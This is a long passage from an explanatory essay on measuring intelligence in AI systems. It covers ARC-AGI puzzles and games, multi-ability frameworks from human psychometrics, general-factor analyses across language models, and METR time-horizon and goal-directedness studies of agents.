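Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be solvable without schooling. They rely only on what some developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, a small set of assumptions that people seem to be born with. For instance, infants expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, and they can tell small numbers apart. Chollet excluded language, arrows and pictures of familiar things so that people and machines could start with similar assumptions. Each puzzle has its own rule, and he kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

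François Chollet, who created ARC, acknowledged that nobody had shown that scores on the test predicted success at anything else, and that solvers had little chance to try an idea and learn from the result. He thought it would be more direct to let solvers ask for new examples and to count how much feedback they needed before they reliably got the answer right.

### From 20% to nearly perfect scores

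People find the original puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition based on the tests, two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. The best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition scored about 20%, using a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, describes later attempts at the test. Making language models larger barely improved their scores. In 2024 a competition entry scored 53.5% using *test-time training*, in which a system adjusts its own network on the examples in each puzzle before answering. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did far better than earlier language models. The foundation considers such models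 the first with some *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. More than 400 untrained people took part in the trials, and at least two solved each puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% and cost about 20 cents a puzzle.

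A year later the winning score was 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The leading commercial models score higher. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 small computer games, 25 of which are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

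In one game, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to reproduce a small picture in the corner of the screen. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played it in spring 2026. The model had found the key that turned the container by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container to copy the picture. In other games, models wasted moves because they treated the games as Tetris or Breakout.

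Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. So when the foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The human benchmark is demanding because it is the upper-median result among the people who completed the level.

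When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 held the record at about 30%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 private games when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels in that set-up at its highest effort setting. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

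The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra thus used fewer moves than people but cost much more. On Chollet's definition, the number of moves matters more than the cost because it is a rough measure of experience.

### Why the games test the criterion most directly

The grid puzzles test whether a solver can find a rule, but they involve very little behaviour because the solver just sees the examples and produces an answer. In the games, a player has to act to learn anything, and each move changes what the player can do next.

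Even on the minimal reading, a player has to do more here than a thermostat does. When it undoes a bad move and tries another, it is correcting itself towards an end state, but first it has to find out what that end state is. This doesn't mean that it chooses its own goals. The foundation's instructions to the models at launch included the sentence "Your goal is to win", and the player has to work out what winning consists of.

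The games also test whether an agent is adaptive in the sense of learning, because a player that learned nothing from the early levels would get stuck. GPT-6 Astra updates its notes as it plays, though its network doesn't change. It invented a shorthand to record its position, the direction it was facing and what it was carrying. In a separate trial in which it could also write programs, it played a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, later added others for fighting and for predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. KataGo, by contrast, lost to the same trick hundreds of times without changing anything.

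The games also partly satisfy the broad reading. To keep them different from each other, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Still, all the games use the same kind of screen, have fixed rules and end in a clear win, so they cover only a small part of the variety a person meets in a week.

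### Search and computing power

A solver might do well by trying a huge number of possibilities, as the winner of the 2020 competition did. The same approach worked best in an early trial of the games in 2025. The winning program learned to predict which moves would change the screen, explored as many of them as it could, and scored 12.58%.

Chollet responded by penalising wasted moves, and squaring the ratio makes the penalty severe. This discourages blind trial and error in the game, but it doesn't limit how many possibilities a model considers before it moves, because the score doesn't count internal computation. The foundation reports the cost of each run next to the score, so readers can judge the amount of computation for themselves.

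Searching in one's head doesn't obviously count against intelligence, since people also consider moves and reject them. A player needs an accurate idea of how the game works to predict the result of a move it hasn't made, and it can get that idea only from what it has already seen. ARC Prize (2025) goes further and describes repeated refinement of a solution as intelligence itself. That seems too strong, because a program can refine its answer by a method that somebody else designed for the purpose.

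### Training on similar puzzles

The objection about training is more serious, and the foundation accepts much of it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. After training on millions of such puzzles, a private one may no longer be very new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours the puzzles use, although the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

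Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only about 17% of the puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, since a system that can only solve ARC puzzles can achieve it.

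In ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to prevent this by making most of the games private and leaving results on the public ones off its official leaderboard. To show how little public scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a *harness*, the software that surrounds a model and manages its inputs and memory. Researchers at Duke University had built this harness with three public games in mind. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another.

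GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to explain away, because the foundation obtained it on private games. But the score counts only the moves a model makes during the test. Chollet's formula also counts what the model learned earlier from similar games, which can't be determined from the score. Human players have also had years of practice with objects, puzzles and often video games. The result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game from very little play, but it doesn't measure the model's intelligence in Chollet's sense.

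### Format and memory

People see the puzzles as pictures, but a language model may receive them as long lists of numbers, so a low score might reflect trouble reading the grid rather than trouble reasoning. Cognizant's researchers found that their small network did better with a design that preserved the two-dimensional layout. The foundation replies that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one game when it used the Duke harness, with no change to the format, so perception could not have been the obstacle. That is a good reply for this game, though the harness may have helped the model read the grid as well as plan. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 have made the question less important for the best models.

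Memory mattered more. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, had put its GPT-5.6 Sol model at a disadvantage. OpenAI ran its own test in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material when it ran out of space. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of the paint game, in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

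Chollet's reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings available to every customer, provided that the developer clearly reports them and their cost. This distinction is reasonable because human players can remember their reasoning between moves, and they would also do badly if they had to start afresh each time.

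The foundation now publishes results for both set-ups. In the standard one, a model can keep only the notes that it chooses to write.

| Model | Standard set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

These differences make it harder to say which agent the test measures, but it seems to be the model together with its memory system. That is no stranger than testing a person, who also uses working memory, as long as the memory system contains no advice about the games.

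### Whether learning is the whole of intelligence

Chollet's definition may be too narrow even if his tests work. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once may learn nothing in the process, yet most people would call the diagnosis intelligent. Chollet would say that the diagnosis shows skill, and that the doctor's intelligence lay in acquiring that skill. This reply keeps skill and intelligence separate only by departing from the ordinary use of "intelligent".

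Chollet accepts that his definition does not capture every aspect of intelligence. Whether efficient learning is sufficient for intelligence matters more for the criterion, and the objection that the definition is too narrow does little to show that it isn't. A machine that learned any task as quickly as a person would soon have the knowledge and judgement that the definition leaves out. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence by the achievement of novel goals, so they should also find it hard to deny that such a machine is intelligent.

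### What a nearly perfect score settles

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he said this was highly speculative and might be completely wrong. The foundation now treats the tests as a series, each meant to measure what people can still do better than machines. It does not regard GPT-6 Astra as an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and a limited format, unlike the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

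A critic may object that the foundation changes the standard whenever a machine does well. Chollet answered a similar complaint in 2019 by arguing that people who considered chess programs intelligent had confused the process of acquiring a skill with the skill itself. That answer works for Deep Blue, which didn't acquire its own skill, but not for a model that works out the goal of an unfamiliar game and wins in fewer moves than most people, because the test requires the model to acquire the skill.

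A better defence of the foundation's new tests is that they address whether a machine has reached AGI, rather than whether it is intelligent. A machine can fall short of AGI and still be intelligent, just as a child can. By crediting earlier models with some fluid intelligence, the foundation has in effect accepted that they are intelligent to some degree. Failing a test of invention also would not show that a machine has no intelligence, since most intelligent people never invent anything important.

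## AI models scored on multi-component theories of human intelligence

The ARC-AGI tests concentrate on one ability, working out an unfamiliar task from very little information. Many psychologists think intelligence consists of several abilities, and they test each one separately. When researchers do the same with a machine, they get a score for each ability instead of a single judgement of whether the machine is intelligent. The scores may show that a program is excellent at algebra but can't remember what someone told it yesterday.

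### Two theories with many abilities

The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model* combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels, with the general factor, *g*, at the top and about sixteen broad abilities below it. These include *fluid reasoning*, also called fluid intelligence, and *comprehension-knowledge*, which includes vocabulary and familiarity with one's culture. The rest range from short-term memory and processing speed to smell and touch. The bottom level, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. The model comes from over a century of factor analysis, and almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it.

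The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the idea of a general factor. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He relied partly on cases of brain damage that destroys one ability and spares others. Musser mentions such cases in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, where people who can no longer understand or speak words may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Gardner's critics reply that people who do well on tests of one of his intelligences often do well on several others, as they would if a general factor existed.

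Neither Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences nor the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model treats adaptation as a separate broad ability. Gardner defines an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products that at least one culture values, so fitting an environment is part of what makes each of his seven abilities an intelligence. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, people adapt by using several abilities together, mainly fluid reasoning to handle new problems and long-term memory to keep what they learn. A machine might therefore adapt well in some settings without an ability that people would use there.

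The theories differ on whether an overall score makes sense. In Gardner's theory, a chatbot could have high linguistic intelligence and no bodily intelligence, and that would fully describe how intelligent it was. A theory with a general factor at the top gives more support to a single overall score.

### Ten abilities with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It bases this definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed that model, is among the paper's 33 authors. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch and weights the remaining ten abilities equally, at 10% each, with a total of 100% meaning AGI.

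| Ability (maximum 10%) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
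| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
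| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten points came from processing images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do, and 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Memory retrieval didn't improve. Both models could quickly produce ideas from what they had learned, but they got none of the four points for accuracy because they often made things up. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

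"Adaptation" appears in the scheme as a part of on-the-spot reasoning worth one point. The example given is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The tester says only whether each card was sorted correctly, and changes the rule without warning once the person has found it. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 1 for adaptation and 1 out of 1 for planning. These two items are the closest to Sternberg and Salter's phrase, and together they are worth 2 points out of 100, although other abilities on the list also help people to adapt and reach their goals.

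The tasks also supply the goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition leaves unclear whether a system only has to perform well when prompted. If so, a program could get full marks without starting anything on its own.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better with the right software around it, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests in September and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the dimensions. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would now get the point for adaptation, because those games also require a player to infer hidden rules from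 feedback. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

### Succeeding without a lasting memory

To test long-term memory storage, an evaluator might ask a model to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before, or to format a balance sheet the way the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that the models' networks stopped changing after training, so they started afresh in every session. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought this one would take a breakthrough.

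A model with this weakness can still achieve many goals. A programmer who wants help with a large piece of software can give it all the code again every morning. The model keeps the code in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, and finds the fault. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to make up for a weakness. They argue that it uses a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine is another example, because it lets a model look up facts that the model can't reliably retrieve from its own network.

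People also use workarounds. A doctor with a poor memory for names reads her notes before each patient comes in, and nobody thinks less of her diagnoses. The objection to workarounds in AI models makes most sense as a prediction that the system will eventually fail at something a person could do. If a model's notes worked as well over a year as its context window does over an hour, it would be hard to say what the model lacked other than similarity to people.

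Human cases also suggest that people can lack an ability without being less intelligent. The writer Helen Keller was deaf and blind from early childhood. On these tests as written, she would have scored zero for vision and hearing and lost 8 of the 10 points for working memory, so she could have scored at most 72%. That would show only that the tests didn't suit her. Henry Molaison, an American who developed severe amnesia after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on IQ tests.

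A system that held a vast number of facts but couldn't reason about anything new would be more like an encyclopaedia than like Keller or Molaison. GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning, if accurate, is therefore much stronger evidence against its intelligence than its zero for hearing, although each zero lowered its score by ten points.

Adding up the points hides such differences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a model could score 90% in total and still be badly impaired by a lack of memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter way of combining the scores, so that strengths can't hide a missing ability.

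The overall score depends heavily on how the component scores are combined. To calculate a geometric mean, an evaluator writes each score as a fraction of its maximum, multiplies the ten fractions and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0%. One more point for memory storage would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 49%, but its ordinary total only from 57% to 58%. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model provides no basis for deciding which calculation is right for a machine.

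### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework, which draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier helped develop a 2007 formula that measured success and left out the abilities behind it. The new framework names those abilities but still assesses what a system can do, not how it does it.

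Goals and adaptation have a larger place in Burnell and colleagues' scheme than in Hendrycks and colleagues'. Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a faculty in its own right, and they define executive functions as abilities that facilitate goal-directed behaviour, such as planning and suppressing an unsuitable response. They also point out that a response may have to be quick to be adaptive. A self-driving car, for example, has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it.

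One proposal is to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The results would show what percentage of these people the system outperformed on each of ten faculties. Scoring above the human median on all ten is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would do it. Human abilities correlate, so the real proportion would be higher, but many intelligent people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

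The framework has produced no scores so far. Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles, and they found too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build the evaluations.

Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of tools that mask a weakness. A model that keeps good notes might therefore score well on memory in the first scheme and badly in the second. Burnell and colleagues concede that their choice makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent. Testing the whole system is more useful for someone deciding what a product can do, but it gives less information about the model itself.

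### A general factor across AI models

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI models. They took 3,862 models from a public website, removed those that were too similar to others, and compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

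All the correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A simple model treats each standardized test score as *a* × *g* + *s*, where *g* is the general factor and *s* is the rest of the score. The general factor then explains a proportion *a*² of the variation in that test. These proportions added up to 7.87 across the 12 tests, so the general factor explained about 66% of the total variation (7.87/12). In people, it usually explains 40% to 50%.

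Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and models don't get tired or bored, so chance affected the scores less. But the average correlation among tests with 52 questions or fewer was still 0.63. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, with nothing on spatial ability, which probably made the factor look stronger than it would in a more varied set.

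Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities below the general factor, in line with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. They found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. This counts against the assumption that a machine's abilities divide up as a person's do, but not decisively, because two of the three reasoning tests consisted of arithmetic problems and none used the picture puzzles that psychologists prefer.

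Later studies found factors at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and interpreted this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The main factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. This suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to confirm this.

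Krakauer also explains why a general factor is less informative for models than for people. If a teacher tests children aged five to fifteen on spelling and long jump, the scores will correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even if the two skills have nothing else in common. Language models likewise improve at almost everything from one generation to the next. They also learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to raise scores on the same well-known tests.

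Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results for openly available models and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a proxy for model size. Once he included size in his statistical model, he no longer needed that factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with general ability, a substantial relationship that still left most of the variation unexplained.

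A general factor can still be useful. The research group Epoch AI gives each model a single capability score, which rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These scores look like IQs, but they compare models with one another, not with people. They are also a poor measure of breadth, which is separate from capability. Musser observes that early language models were general but not very good.

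### Whether human tests work on machines

A short vocabulary test is one of the better quick guides to a person's general ability. One likely reason is that people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, so someone who knows a lot of words has probably been good at this for years. A language model has been trained on thousands of uses of nearly every word. It may define "obdurate" perfectly, but a tester can infer much less from its answer than from a person's about how it would handle a new problem.

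Scoring AI models on human abilities raises a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have validated IQ tests by studying people, and that evidence doesn't necessarily apply to machines. In Musser's account, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that language and reasoning have no clean boundary in a language model, though brain damage can separate them in a person. If Agüera y Arcas is right, a list of separate human abilities may be the wrong basis for scoring such a model.

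Training makes the scores even harder to interpret because a model may already have practised on similar questions, as with the ARC puzzles. Kearns cites studies in which a model's scores changed sharply when researchers only reworded questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a correct answer gets the same score whether it comes from sound reasoning, memory, a search tool or a lucky association.

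An AI model's score on Raven's Progressive Matrices can depend heavily on how the puzzles are presented. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver chooses the shape that completes the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that in 2025 the top models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given written descriptions. The written version removes most of the visual work, so it is a fairer test of a model's reasoning, but it is no longer the test that people take. Reporting either result simply as the model's IQ would be misleading.

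Researchers who use human tests on AI models have responded to criticism of the method in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can reword them or write new ones. They also test narrow abilities separately, so a strength in one is less likely to mask a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues want private questions, a variety of formats and checks by independent examiners. These measures deal fairly well with memorised answers, but they don't show that a score means the same for a model as for a person.

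Burnell and colleagues can answer that a test score doesn't need to mean the same for a machine as for a person, since they compare what systems and people can do and leave open how they do it. They accept that some human faculties may not matter in machines and that machines may have faculties people lack. On this view, a reasoning test is valid for a machine if it predicts how well the machine will reason on other tasks, which researchers can check by testing machines. The correlations Ilić and Gignac found are some evidence of this kind, and Kearns's statistical model predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than earlier methods did. But most of this evidence uses one written test to predict another, so Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing systems on the work they will do.

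Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. They cited a 2011 challenge from Douglas Detterman, issued after IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Detterman proposed that experts write a new set of IQ tests for computers. In the easier version, programmers could add data and methods after seeing what the tests required. In the harder one, the computer would have to organise the information for itself, and only success in this version would show true intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggested that language models had perhaps met the harder challenge to some extent, since their developers are not supposed to train them on the tests. Whether they had depends on how closely the training material resembled the questions, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

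## Language-model agents on long tasks

Tests based on human abilities mostly give a model one short question at a time. A *language-model agent* can spend hours on a single job, trying something, seeing the result and trying something else, so its behaviour looks much more like what Sternberg and Salter described. Companies differ in how they define such agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasises the model's control over its own process and tools.

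*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) defines an AI agent's behaviour as goal-directed actions that unfold over time and adapt to feedback. This is close to Sternberg and Salter's phrase, but a definition is not evidence that any particular system behaves this way.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers put it inside a harness, which connects the model's text to the outside world in a loop:

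1. The harness gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a text editor and a command line.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for example to open a file.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context window.
4. The model produces its next request on the basis of everything in the window.
5. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or runs out of time or money.

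A long job can produce more text than the context window holds. The harness may then replace older material with a summary, or the model may keep notes in a file and open them when it needs them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of memory from what a model stored in its parameters during training. The parameters, or weights, usually stay fixed while the agent works, so whatever it finds out during a job is in the text it has collected or the files it has changed.

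### A first attempt that fails

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software tasks. One task, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that processes payments without counting any of them twice. The records arrive from different time zones and in different currencies, and the specification is 3,000 words long. Human experts took almost 24 hours on average.

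Suppose an agent is asked to write a program that matches payment records from different systems. Its program treats two records as one payment if the dates match and the amounts agree after currency conversion. The agent runs some tests, and one fails. A customer in New York paid at 11.30 p.m. on 3 March, and the seller's system in Tokyo recorded the payment a minute later, when it was already 4 March there, so the program counted it twice.

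The agent guesses that the exchange rate has caused a rounding error, so it lets the amounts differ by up to 2%. The same test still fails, and another now fails too because the program merges separate purchases of $100 and $101. The agent undoes the change and prints the two original records side by side. The dates differ because it was already 4 March in Tokyo, although the payment times are only a minute apart. The agent rewrites the program to convert all times to one standard before comparing them, and the tests pass.

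An agent that works like this meets the criterion on its minimal reading, because it adjusts its behaviour to reach an end state. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, which tried settings at random, it also uses its failures to find out what is wrong.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how long a task an agent can manage. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. They timed human experts on a large set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

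*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the agent will complete a 54-hour task one time in three and a task of just under 7 hours four times in five. A long time horizon therefore does not mean that the agent is reliable on tasks of that length.

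The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

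Equal steps in human time aren't necessarily equal steps in difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

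The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes limitations that METR listed for its original tasks. A computer could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few penalised mistakes or required the agent to use a limited resource efficiently. An agent on such a task can undo a bad idea and lose almost nothing, while a person who sends the wrong payment to a real customer can't always reverse it.

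METR's November update added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at designing evaluations, reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

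Evidence from real work is mixed too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

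These figures suggest a time horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's tasks, far below the 27 hours on METR's. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of the tasks agents can complete in real research. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated the human times, and researchers may hand over harder jobs as agents improve. But Naam is probably right that tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring are easier than most real work. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on METR's chart, but a weak reason to doubt that the agents are intelligent, since most intelligent people couldn't do a few hours of an AI researcher's work either.

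*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that human freelancers had been paid to complete. A project counted as a success if the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

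The index is better evidence for the broad reading than a test limited to software, because each client wants something different. An agent that matches professionals on two projects in five can't depend on one narrow skill. It still fails on most projects, but the standard is demanding, since few freelancers could match specialists outside their own field.

### Whether agents really pursue the goals they are given

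An agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

(actual performance – random performance) / (best possible performance – random performance)

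"Best possible" means the best that a model with these abilities could do. Suppose the goal is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model that used its abilities fully would average 18. If it actually averages 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

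The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Suppose two blocks are 9.2 and 8 centimetres tall. If a model measures each block once, the shorter one will appear taller about one time in six. This will almost never happen if the model averages 16 measurements of each.

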